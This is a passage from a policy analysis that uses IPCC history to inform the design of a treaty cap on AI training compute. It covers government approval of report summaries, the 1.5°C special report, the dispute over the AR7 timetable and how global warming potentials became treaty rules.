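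Dubash and his colleagues explain the fight over income groups well, but their argument doesn't fit the removal of Stavins's section. There were several defensible ways to group countries, and the authors' choice would have helped some negotiating positions and harmed others. Stavins's text assessed research on how governments cooperate. By his account, governments removed it because it conflicted with their interests, without questioning its scientific validity. Removing text for that reason is much closer to political interference.

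The usual defence of approval is that it commits governments to the text that remains. Stavins largely accepted this in a follow-up, published by Resources as *Understanding the IPCC*. He noted that governments had removed text from his section but added none, and he thought it "hardly trivial" that they had all formally agreed that climate change is real, that human activity causes it and that it poses significant threats. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) similarly describes approval as a way of building governments' ownership, in which scientific facts become diplomatic ones.

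Approval also gives a say to countries with few authors. Martin Khor, who headed the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, complained in *Indian climate experts slam latest IPCC report* that most authors and most of the literature came from the West. If a country has had little influence on the chapters, the plenary may be its best chance to challenge how they present the issue.

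Approval commits governments only loosely, however. At a UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to welcome the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, two months after the Panel had approved its summary. Approval makes it awkward for a government to call a finding false later, but it doesn't oblige the government to act on the finding or welcome the report.

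### How approval changes summaries in general

Berlin was not typical, because review and approval normally make IPCC summaries longer. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts in 2016 and found growth of between 17% and 53% in the fourth and fifth assessments, a result that *The Politics of Approval* also cites. Summaries shrank in politically sensitive cases where governments failed to reach consensus. In one summary that Mach's team tracked throughout, most changes came before the approval session, as the authors responded to written comments. If other summaries follow the same pattern, an AI body could do most of its government review in writing and keep the plenary for the few sentences that matter most.

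The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments lengthened it to make it harder to use. Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages about cutting emissions, which leaves room for burning fossil fuels with carbon capture. But most interventions replace words or reorder sentences, and some make difficult science clearer.

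*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a study for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, describes the research behind these judgements, which included interviews, a survey of authors, and Hughes's observation of a plenary in 2010 and two approval sessions in 2022. Hughes also counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each government in its reports on the three working groups' approval sessions in the sixth assessment. The EU and its members accounted for 24% of the interventions, India for 15%, Saudi Arabia for 11% and the United States for 9%. About 30 of the roughly 100 governments that attended formed the active core. The count measures activity rather than influence, and it misses much of what happens in contact groups, where the Bulletin doesn't name the speakers.

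Small delegations are at a disadvantage. Hughes looked at five sessions that approved the synthesis reports of different assessments and found that, of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who could not follow two contact groups at once. In 2023, delegates worked around the clock from Friday until Sunday evening, which was particularly hard on small delegations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*. Some cope by coordinating with countries that share their position, as De Pryck has observed among the blocs that negotiate together in the UN climate talks.

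Written comments also favor some countries. Crippa and Bayer found that governments with authors from their own country had an advantage, which applied equally to requests to add text and requests to delete it. An AI body that moved more of its review into writing would therefore reduce the problem of the single exhausted delegate, but it would give more weight to countries with many specialists.

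### Whether consensus understates risk

A text that every government must accept might end up with the mildest wording. Several episodes are consistent with this. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, though "very likely" stayed in the approved text. A lead author reportedly walked out of another session that year after objections from the same two countries lowered the stated certainty of a finding. In Berlin, China persuaded the plenary to delete a warning that temperatures higher than those projected "cannot be excluded".

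Some governments push in the opposite direction. In the same Berlin passage, Saint Lucia and Norway persuaded the plenary to restore median estimates of warming, and the approved text also gave a wider range of temperatures. Caribbean states, which have a lot to lose from rising seas, now often speak in favour of the authors and more urgent language.

Much of the caution may come from the scientists themselves. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies of past projections and found that IPCC reports on the physical science had underestimated some important changes and, less often, overestimated others. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism caused this. For example, the IPCC's main 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out a possible acceleration in ice-sheet flow because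 its authors found too little published research to quantify it.

Abolishing government approval would not eliminate that kind of caution. The claim that approval adds a further bias is plausible but unproven, because it rests mostly on individual episodes. The direction of the bias would matter greatly for a compute cap, since underestimating algorithmic efficiency would leave the cap too high.

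### What delegates would dispute in a summary about AI compute

Material that identifies particular countries or companies would be most at risk. A chart of the largest training runs by country would probably show mostly American and Chinese runs. A sentence giving the share of the five largest developers would expose companies much as Germany's sentence would have exposed ten countries. Companies would have no vote, but their governments could object for them, perhaps by arguing that the figures were trade secrets.

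Delegates would also argue about which country compute should count towards. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the authors could assign the compute to the company's home country or to the country where the chips run. This resembles the choice in Berlin between counting emissions where they occur and counting them where people consume the resulting goods. Another contentious chart would separate countries that have already trained models above the cap from those that have not. Countries without such models might want the history on record to support a case for special treatment, as developing countries did in Berlin, while countries with them might prefer to discuss the future.

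The period an estimate covers would matter too. In Berlin, Saudi Arabia wanted the summary to describe emissions since 1970, while Germany thought the years from 2000 to 2010 were the most relevant. Estimates of g could differ between a long period and a recent one, and a government that wanted a looser cap would have reason to favour whichever gave the lower value.

Two of the IPCC's ways of breaking a deadlock would work badly for compute thresholds. Delegates in Berlin could settle on "about half" when they disagreed about an exact amount, but a developer needs to know precisely how many FLOP a treaty allows. And the threat of a critical footnote, which swayed Saudi Arabia in 1995, would have less effect on the United States or China, because a cap depends on their participation.

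Deleting a single clause could weaken the cap. Suppose a chapter gives 3 as its best estimate of g but says 5 is also plausible, and delegates approve the best estimate and cut the rest. The parties then lower the cap threefold each year. If the true value is 5, the cap should have fallen by a factor of 25 after two years but has fallen by a factor of only 9, so it is about 2.8 times as high as it should be. The authors could object that the missing clause was important, but not that the approved sentence contradicted their chapter.

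## A report made on request: global warming of 1.5 °C, 2015 to 2018

The Berlin summary was part of a full assessment that the IPCC had planned years ahead. Governments can also request a special report on a single question between assessments. In December 2015, the countries meeting in Paris under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) asked for one, due in 2018, on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emission cuts that would hold warming to that level. The IPCC delivered it in October 2018, 34 months later. A request from parties to a compute treaty for a new estimate of algorithmic efficiency would be similar.

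The question came out of a political bargain in the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Small island states had promoted the lower figure since 2008. When governments adopted it, little was known about how much damage it would avoid or how to meet it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018).

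### From Paris to Incheon

Most of the dates below come from the report's official IPCC page, *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*. The dates for selecting the authors, their first meeting and the final government comments come from a schedule the IPCC drew up in advance.

| Date | Step | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Treaty parties in Paris request the report | 0 |
| 11–13 April 2016 | The Panel accepts the request in Nairobi | 4 |
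| 15–18 August 2016 | A scoping meeting in Geneva drafts an outline | 8 |
| 17–20 October 2016 | The Panel approves the outline in Bangkok | 10 |
| 31 October–11 December 2016 | Governments and others nominate authors | 11–12 |
| 29 January 2017 | The IPCC selects the authors | 13 |
| 6–12 March 2017 | The authors meet for the first time, in Brazil | 15 |
| 31 July–24 September 2017 | Experts review the first draft | 20–21 |
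| 8 January–25 February 2018 | Governments and experts review the second draft | 25–26 |
| 15 May 2018 | Literature cut-off: journals must have accepted a paper by this date | 29 |
| 4 June–29 July 2018 | Governments comment on the final draft of the summary | 30–32 |
| 1–6 October 2018 | Governments approve the summary in Incheon, South Korea | 34 |

The authors first met 15 months after the request, and much of that time was spent waiting for other meetings. The Panel could not accept the request until its April session. The IPCC's *Special Report on the impacts of global warming of 1.5ºC* records that about 130 experts and Bureau members then worked out an outline in August, starting without a set structure. The Panel could not approve the outline until October. The call for authors brought 560 nominations for 86 places. An AI body with a standing group of authors could avoid most of this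 delay if its treaty also set one question for all its reports.

Another 83 weeks passed between the authors' first meeting and the end of the approval session. The three rounds of comment took only 23 of those weeks. The second round lasted seven weeks, one less than the usual minimum. Writing and rewriting took about 50 weeks, and nine more passed between the end of the final comment round and the start of the session. The authors had more than 6,000 references to assess and 42,001 comments to answer, from 796 experts and 65 governments, according to *Time to Translate Research Findings on Global Warming of 1.5°C into Policy*, a commentary from the Japanese research institute IGES.

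A report on a single number could be much shorter and quicker to redraft. The review periods are harder to shorten, because the rules fix them regardless of a report's length. Suppose authors already in post need four weeks to write each of three drafts, and another four to prepare for a one-week approval session. With the minimum 22 weeks of comment, the process would take 39 weeks, or nine months. Even that may be optimistic, because under Appendix A, co-chairs should also avoid running government reviews of different reports at the same time, or during UNFCCC sessions. A body with several reports in progress would therefore have to leave gaps.

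The review lag is shorter than the time it takes to produce a report, because authors add papers until shortly before the final draft. For the 1.5°C report, just under five months passed between the literature cut-off and approval. In that time, a compute cap would loosen by a factor of about 1.5 if g = 3. The lag would be longer in practice, because the data in a paper are older than the paper and the treaty parties would still have to act on the report.

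The last review open to outside experts closed in February 2018, but authors could add papers until the cut-off in May. No outside expert would check how the report treated those papers, because the final review round was for governments and covered only the summary. This may not matter much for climate science, where one more paper seldom changes a finding. But an estimate of g could depend heavily on results from the last few months, which would get the least scrutiny.

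### What a faster report would have lost

Researchers produced much of the work that the report needed in response to the request. The authors had worried that there would be too little research to assess, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the response surprised them. *The Politics of Approval* describes 1.5°C as a figure that few scientists had studied before Paris and that the report helped make a legitimate target for research and negotiation.

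Researchers could respond because they had more than two years between the request and the cut-off. If the IPCC had answered in nine months, it would have had much less research to assess. Even so, important gaps remained in research on the carbon that land and oceans absorb, and the summary described research on the total cost of meeting 1.5°C as limited. Saudi Arabia later used such gaps to argue against the report.

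A request for a new estimate of g might prompt research in the same way, and researchers can run some AI experiments in weeks. But few people work on the question, so an AI body would probably do better to announce a regular timetable of reviews than to call each one as needed. Researchers could then plan their studies around the timetable.

### Technical Papers

The IPCC's quicker route is the Technical Paper, which doesn't need approval in plenary. Treaty parties can request one, and the Bureau can agree without waiting for the Panel to meet. Experts and governments comment together for four weeks, then governments alone comment for another four, so the minimum comment time is eight weeks instead of 22.

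The Bureau acts as an editorial board, so a government that objects may get a footnote but can't stop the paper. In return, the paper has less authority and must carry a notice that the Panel has not considered it "for formal acceptance or approval".

This route is unsuitable for updating a threshold because it bars new evidence. The IPCC does let authors run some new emission profiles through the models from its earlier reports to see how the results change. Under the same rule, an AI body could use the model in its last full report to calculate what the cap would be if g were 2, 3 or 5, but it could not use a measurement published since then to decide which value was right.

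An AI body could copy the quick procedure and drop the restriction on evidence. But the restriction probably helps governments tolerate a procedure without plenary approval, because they have already accepted the reports the paper draws on. Without the restriction, a few dozen scientists in the Bureau could publish a new value of g that no government had endorsed. The review would be faster and possibly more accurate, but a government that disliked the value could reject it more easily.

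### The report on cities

Special reports can be slow. When the Panel accepted the request from Paris at its Nairobi session in April 2016, it also agreed to produce a special report on cities. The Panel agreed on its outline at a session that ended in August 2024. In early 2025 the IPCC chose 97 experts from 1,201 nominations, and it scheduled the release for March 2027, almost eleven years after agreeing to produce the report.

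The procedure explains little of the difference. The cities report should take about 31 months from outline to release, compared with 24 for the report on 1.5°C. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting, because the Panel had assigned the cities report to the seventh assessment cycle, which did not begin until July 2023. The Panel also agreed in Nairobi to a special report on land, which went ahead in the sixth cycle. According to the IPCC schedule, that report came out 22 months after its authors first met in October 2017, only slightly longer than the 19 months for the report on 1.5°C.

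The parties asked for the 1.5°C report in 2018 because they planned to review their collective progress at that December's climate conference. The IPCC kept almost exactly to its schedule, holding the approval session one week later than planned. A treaty could give an AI body a similar deadline by setting the date of each decision on the cap and requiring the report before it. Otherwise governments could delay an unwelcome review by giving it a low priority.

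### Approval in Incheon

The tight schedule strained the approval session. The authors had revised the summary in response to more than 3,600 government comments, and delegates received the new version only on the evening before the session. Saudi Arabia, India, Bolivia and four other countries complained because they had prepared from the June draft. The session ended 22 hours late, according to *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018), an account for the Third World Network.

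Some of the hardest arguments were about issues that governments had not settled in the climate negotiations. In one, governments argued through Friday night into Saturday over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement at all. The co-chairs eventually used the procedure for cases where consensus cannot be reached, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt had their reservations recorded. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* reports that Saudi Arabia stopped blocking the summary when it faced being named as the only country doing so, the same pressure that had worked in Madrid in 1995.

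The approved summary kept the main findings, including that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. After the approval, the United States declared that by accepting the report and approving its summary, it was not endorsing the report's findings or the summary's key messages.

### The dispute over "welcoming" the report

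Two months later the same governments met at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland. On 8 December a committee that advises the treaty parties on science had to decide how to acknowledge the report. The draft conclusions would have noted it. The Maldives, speaking for small island states, asked the committee to welcome it instead, and the EU, the least developed countries and many others supported the request. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed the change, and the United States repeated that it had not endorsed the report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018).

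Someone then suggested welcoming "the effort of the IPCC experts". Many of the report's supporters rejected this as too weak, and the committee postponed the matter until its next session. A State Department spokesman told Scientific American that the United States would note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming it "would denote endorsement". Saleem Huq, who directed a climate research centre in Bangladesh, found it "amazing" that governments which had accepted the report in one forum would not acknowledge it in another.

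The conference's final decision, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself. It described the report as reflecting the best available science and invited countries to use it in their discussions. But negotiators had removed a passage summarising the key findings, according to *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice* by C2ES, an American climate policy organisation.

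The committee returned to the report in Bonn in June 2019. A draft from the day before the final text, the UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), had 16 paragraphs. It gave the level to which emissions would have to fall by 2030, welcomed that some countries were already using the report to update their climate pledges, and raised concerns about gaps in the science that could hamper decisions. The final text had five paragraphs. It thanked the IPCC and closed the agenda item, but left out the emissions figure and the concerns about gaps in the science. One participant told Climate Home News, in *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks*, that leaving the report out of formal negotiations was a mistake but better than accepting a "shopping list of issues".

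### What governments had agreed to

The IPCC's rules allow the American position. Under Appendix A, approving a summary signifies that it is consistent with the full report. Read narrowly, this means that a government approving a summary certifies only that the summary represents the scientists' work fairly, even though line-by-line approval sounds like agreement with the content. The United States could then add, correctly, that nobody had gone through the chapters line by line and that they remained the authors' responsibility.

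Even on the broader reading, a country can agree that holding warming to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2030 and still decide the goal is too expensive. A more convincing finding gives an oil exporter a stronger reason to keep it out of the negotiations.

The report still influenced policy. The Third World Network reported that New Zealand had wanted the Bonn conclusions to record that countries were using the findings. Later in 2019, New Zealand passed a climate law that took its target range for methane from the report's scenarios. The British government had said it would seek advice on its long-term target once the report was out. It did so in October 2018, and by June 2019 Parliament had replaced the target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero. Both governments were already inclined to act, so the report probably affected their targets and timing more than their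 willingness to act.

The clearest effect on the treaty process came in November 2021, when the parties met in Glasgow and recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around mid-century. These figures are almost exactly those in the summary approved in Incheon. Approval of the 2018 report was not the only cause, since the United States had a new president by then and the IPCC had published further evidence, but it kept an agreed number available until governments were ready to use it.

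A compute cap could not wait three years for such a change. To avoid the delay, a treaty could make the cap change automatically when governments approve a new value of g. Governments would then have much more reason to fight over that value in the approval session. The United States and Saudi Arabia may have accepted the 1.5°C summary partly because approving it committed them to so little. If the treaty left the cap to a separate decision, the approval session would probably be calmer, but a government could approve the estimate in October and refuse the lower cap in December.

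## Governments' dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable, 2023 to 2026

The Panel also sets the timetable and budget for its reports by consensus, so a few governments that dislike where an assessment is heading can delay it before its authors have any findings to defend at an approval session. Between January 2024 and October 2026, the Panel met six times without agreeing when to publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment (AR7).

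### How long earlier cycles took

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* from April 2026 gives the dates of every cycle. The last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Assessment | Cycle began | Time to agree a schedule | Start to last working group report | Start to synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | 7 months | 1 year 9 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | Feb 1992 | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 10 months | 3 years 10 months |
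| Third | Sep 1997 | 1 year 1 month | 3 years 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | 1 year 8 months | 5 years 1 month | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | 1 year 5 months | 6 years | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | 1 year 11 months | 6 years 6 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | Jul 2023 | No agreement after 3 years 4 months | Undecided | Over 6 years, if finished in late 2029 |

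In earlier assessment cycles, a long wait for a schedule did not always mean that governments disagreed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025), governments agreed the plans for the fifth and sixth assessments "with little difficulty". The Panel meets only once or twice a year, and nobody was in a hurry. The IPCC's authors can also start work without a full schedule, as they have in the current cycle.

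### From Istanbul to Singapore

The current dispute is about the global stocktake, a review under the Paris Agreement of the world's collective progress on climate change. It takes place every five years, and the second is due to finish at the UN climate conference in November 2028. IPCC cycles now last six or seven years, so the two schedules don't stay aligned. Governments noticed this in 2017, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an account for the Third World Network. A task group considered cutting the cycle to five years, extending it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktakes, but could not agree on any of these options. When the first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, the treaty parties invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the next one.

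In Istanbul in January 2024, the Panel agreed to finish the synthesis report by late 2029 but did not set dates for the three working group reports that come before it. In Sofia later that year, the co-chairs proposed completing all three between May and August 2028, but governments again failed to agree. The next session, in Hangzhou in early 2025, ran more than 30 hours over schedule. Many delegations from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave, and the others took the final decisions without them, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*.

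By the Lima session in October 2025, a majority of governments supported the 2028 dates, while a number that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin called "smaller, but growing" opposed them. The co-chairs offered longer reviews and moved the last two approval sessions to July and September 2028. Grenada described this as a "compromise of a compromise", but the opponents thought it did not address most of their concerns. Unable to agree, the Panel authorised one more year of work, which its chair, Jim Skea, had earlier called the "worst option".

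In Bangkok in March 2026, governments could not agree on how to prepare for their next discussion of the timetable. Skea had left it off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign of flexibility. India, Saudi Arabia and others insisted on adding it, although some small delegations had stayed at home because it was not listed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes how each camp then used the consensus rule to block the other. A draft decision would have set up a task group to work on the timetable between sessions. India, Brazil, China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia were among its supporters, but eleven governments, including Belgium, Chile and Panama, refused it. Skea then removed the task group from the text, and eighteen governments opposed that version.

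The Addis Ababa session, from 12 to 16 October, at least narrowed the choice. On the second-to-last day a contact group produced seven timetables and reduced them to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

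The timetable options barely differ on the physical science report. The dispute is over the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear more directly on what governments should do and pay for. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening after it overran and many delegations from poor and island states again had to leave (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review timeline*, Reuters). The Panel had also failed to agree a budget, so it was due to end the year without authority to spend money in 2027.

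Governments met again online in December and agreed the 2027 budget early on the 4th. The Spanish news agency EFE's *Acuerdo presupuestario global reactiva organismo encargado del cambio climático de la ONU* (2026) described the agreement as allowing the IPCC to function again. Governments deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's press release said that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, told the newspaper Le Figaro that the release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief had also heard that the decision covered work only up to the Singapore meeting.

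The deferral may have favoured a later publication date. Skea had warned that the competing timetables would start to diverge in 2027, and that finishing all the reports in time for the stocktake depended on a decision by the end of 2026. Each time the Panel failed to decide, governments that wanted publication in 2029 could get closer to that date even if they persuaded no others.

### The case for 2028 and the case for more time

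The stocktake is meant to guide the next round of national climate targets, so many governments want the latest assessment to be available when it concludes. They include most developed countries, the small island states and many of the least developed countries. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in the first stocktake's workshops and challenged governments' arguments. He fears that "so-called science" would enter the process if the new assessment were missing. Governments could use other sources in 2028, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on emissions, but these lack the IPCC's formal standing.

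Even the 2028 dates are late for the stocktake, whose technical phase ends in June 2028. Under option 1, only the physical science report would arrive before then. The other two reports could inform only the political negotiations at the end.

The governments asking for more time include India, Saudi Arabia, China, Russia, Kenya and South Africa. Patricia Nying'uro, who runs Kenya's focal point, argues that researchers in developing countries would not have time to finish and publish their studies before the literature cut-off. Ministries with few specialists would also have to review long drafts from several working groups in quick succession. *Clash over IPCC's AR7 timeline amid pressure to align with 2028 global stocktake* (Bomzan, 2025) reports the requests India made in Lima. India wanted eight weeks for each review, no reviews during the months of climate negotiations, and a month between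 each review and the next authors' meeting. It also opposed back-to-back approval sessions.

India has another argument that is harder to answer. It said that even if the IPCC rushed this assessment, no working group report from the next cycle could be ready for the third stocktake in 2033, so hurrying now would solve the problem only once.

Both sides have exaggerated how unusual the other's timetable is. Under option 1, the last working group report would appear five years and two months after the cycle began, about the same as in the fourth assessment. Under option 3, it would take six years, as in the fifth. The sixth took longer, but its authors had to produce three special reports and work through a pandemic, while the seventh has one special report. However, authors now have far more literature to read than they did in 2007.

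Some focal points nominate nobody and some delegations have only one member, which suggests that the concern about capacity is real. But the countries with the least capacity disagree about what would help them. Burundi and Tanzania want a slower timetable. Vanuatu argued in Lima that delay would harm inclusion, because countries would go into important meetings without the information they needed.

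### The charge of obstruction

Some critics think the concern for poorer countries is partly a cover. After Bangkok, the French government expressed "deep concern over attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone" the reports. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia said the opponents resembled the group that had slowed or blocked talks on cutting emissions in the UN climate negotiations. Lisa Schipper, a geographer at the University of Bonn and former IPCC author, called the refusal to set a deadline "a clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that a Pacific island envoy afterwards blamed "a handful of countries".

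The accused governments reject this. India said in Addis Ababa that its position came from "profound concerns" about whether scientists in developing countries could take part. Saudi Arabia accused the other side of letting "the political priorities of a select group" drive the work. South Africa complained in Lima that some delegations had used intimidation to make developing countries change their positions.

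Two observers who did not represent governments gave mixed assessments. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also found some points about inclusion legitimate. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who watched the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, said the blocking governments had genuine concerns about equity in climate models. She was less convinced by their complaints about reviewing capacity, which small island states and many of the least developed countries had not raised. She suspected the governments were using these complaints to cover for reasons they would not give in public.

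The evidence cannot establish what any one government intended, because an overstretched ministry and an oil exporter seeking delay would both ask for longer reviews and more time between meetings. The opponents also pressed for the timetable to go on the Bangkok agenda, which would be surprising if they only wanted to stall, although they did want later dates.

Naming the objectors helped to end the standoffs in Madrid and Incheon, but it has less force here because there are so many of them. Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, still suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that it might be time "to declare that most agree and who blocks". The Panel can't agree to do this even in its own minutes. In Bangkok, Germany and France wanted the official minutes to show which country had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed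 counting speakers, and India said that the number of countries for or against a position did not matter under consensus. The minutes of three sessions remained unapproved.

### The American withdrawal and the trust fund

The timetable dispute began a year before the United States stopped attending and two years before it announced, in January 2026, that it would withdraw, so American absence did not cause the deadlock. It did not make consensus easier either. Some Americans still have roles in the organisation despite their government's departure. Katherine Calvin still co-chairs the mitigation group, and Ko Barrett was serving as the IPCC's interim secretary in October 2026.

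The financial loss is more serious. The IPCC's trust fund, which pays for its meetings and helps authors from poorer countries to travel, depends largely on voluntary contributions. The United States had supplied 30% of all direct contributions since 1988, but it paid nothing in the first half of 2025. The fund started that year with 17.8 million Swiss francs. By the end of June it had received 1.2 million and spent 2.9 million.

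In Bangkok the secretariat projected that the IPCC would run out of money by the end of 2028, when the main reports may be due. It set out possible savings, including fully online meetings, which Saudi Arabia and Kenya said would put poorer countries at a disadvantage. According to Carbon Brief's account of the session, *IPCC* (2026), Skea was less worried. He said other countries had filled the gap during the first Trump administration and were starting to do so again. Sweden has promised to raise its contribution by 150%, and South Korea to double its own. In November, Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that scientists working on the reports had nonetheless published an open letter about the funding and the timetable.

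The budget also became tied to the timetable, because each year's costs depend on how many meetings are held. Saudi Arabia warned in Bangkok that the Panel might not approve a budget without a timetable, and in October the Panel approved neither. By December, with funding about to stop, governments had agreed on a budget without a timetable. In *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, Basu (2026) lists the same opposing camps on the timetable as before, so the funding deadline seems to have shifted governments' positions only on the budget.

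### What a compute treaty should settle at the start

Fixed dates for decisions on the cap, like the deadline for the 1.5°C report, would avoid much of this dispute. The treaty's drafters should also settle when each review begins and when authors stop accepting new evidence. Minimum review periods, which India requested, would be reasonable to negotiate at that stage, before anyone knew which result a delay would favour. The parties should also put the scientific review and the political decision on the same cycle, unlike the IPCC and the Paris Agreement, whose cycles differ.

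The mitigation report would appear ten months later under option 3 than under option 1. With g = 3, a cap would loosen by a factor of 2.5 in that time.

In Bangkok, the Netherlands suggested that IPCC members use the UN's scale of assessments as a guide to their contributions. This scale sets each country's share of the UN budget according to its ability to pay. A compute treaty could make such shares compulsory. A government could still refuse to pay, so the review body would need a reserve large enough to complete at least one review without its biggest contributor. If the parties failed to agree a new budget, the previous year's could continue. That would remove the pressure that produced the agreement in December 2026, but it would stop a government from using the budget to bargain over the review.

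The treaty also needs a rule for what happens when the parties can't reach consensus. Under the IPCC's principles, members are asked to use "all best endeavors" to reach consensus. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia wanted a rule requiring consensus even for procedural decisions, which suggests that the existing wording leaves some room for a vote. A compute treaty could keep consensus for endorsing the findings and let a two-thirds majority decide on meetings, agendas and spending. Outvoted governments might then trust the findings less, especially if the same governments lost every time. But they would keep their say over the findings, and they could not stop the review from taking place.

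The most important rule is the one that sets the cap when the parties can't agree. Keeping the old cap would reward governments for blocking agreement, so the treaty could instead lower it by a set factor each year unless the parties agree on a different cap. Governments that wanted a looser cap would then have to persuade the others.

An automatic cut would cause its own problem if the factor were wrong. Suppose the treaty divides the cap by 3 each year, but efficiency only doubles. After three years the cap would have been divided by 27 when dividing it by 8 was enough, making it about 3.4 times too strict. Governments content with the stricter cap could block the correction, and a country with a large AI industry might leave the treaty rather than wait for them to agree.

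## How an IPCC number becomes a treaty rule: global warming potentials

Writing a yearly cut in the compute threshold into a treaty would turn an estimate of algorithmic efficiency into law. The IPCC has no power to make law. It informs policy without prescribing it, and its principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on a particular policy.

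Governments have nevertheless made some IPCC numbers binding through separate decisions under the climate treaties. The clearest case is the global warming potential (GWP), which converts a tonne of another greenhouse gas into the equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### What the number measures

Countries emit several greenhouse gases, and a target for the total needs a common unit. A GWP compares the heat that one tonne of a gas traps over H years with the heat that one tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. In the notation below, adapted from the UNFCCC's *Information on Global Warming Potentials* (2004), A is the heat trapped by each tonne of the gas while it is in the air, and x(t) is the share still there after t years. B and c(t) are the same quantities for carbon dioxide:

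GWP = ∫₀ᴴ A·x(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ B·c(t) dt

In 1990 the European Community emitted 20.3 million tonnes of methane. With a GWP of 21, that counted as about 427 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a tenth of the Community's total.

A gas's global warming potential depends heavily on the time horizon, H. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air, while some carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so methane's potential falls as H gets longer. The IPCC's third assessment put it at 62 over 20 years, 23 over 100 years and 7 over 500 years.

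Physics can't determine which period to use. The IPCC introduced the index in 1990 to illustrate how hard it was to compare gases, and offered three periods only as "candidates for discussion", according to the UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023). A United Nations record of the treaty talks shows that negotiators later invited the IPCC to supply values for five periods between 20 and 500 years. In 1995 the treaty parties chose 100 years. *Making climate change negotiable* (Skodvin, 1999) notes that scientists regarded this as a political choice. The choice of period mattered a great deal to New Zealand, whose many farm animals produce methane. Moving from 20 years to 500 would reduce the country's calculated total emissions by 70%.

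Skodvin also explains that governments took up the index so quickly because it let them promise to cut greenhouse gases in general without promising to cut carbon dioxide, which comes from the fuels industrial economies depend on. In her account, scientists then partly lost control of the concept. Research to refine the values sped up, while research on whether the index measured the right thing received less attention. The IPCC declined to recommend a particular index in its sixth assessment because the best choice depends on the policy goal, but by then the 100-year GWP had been part of treaty practice for a quarter-century.

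### Methane in the science and in the law

The methane figures of 21, 25 and 28 are correct, but they leave out several values that the IPCC published and the parties used only briefly or not at all. The decisions in this table come from *Common metrics*, the UNFCCC's history of the subject.

| IPCC report | Methane over 100 years | When the parties agreed to use it | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
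| Special report, 1994 | 24.5 | 1995 | Optional use in national reports |
| Second assessment, 1995 | 21 | 1996 and 1997 | Kyoto targets for 2008–2012, and industrialised countries' inventories until 2015 |
| Third assessment, 2001 | 23 | Never | Nothing |
| Fourth assessment, 2007 | 25 | 2011 and 2013 | Kyoto targets for 2013–2020, and industrialised countries' inventories from 2015 |
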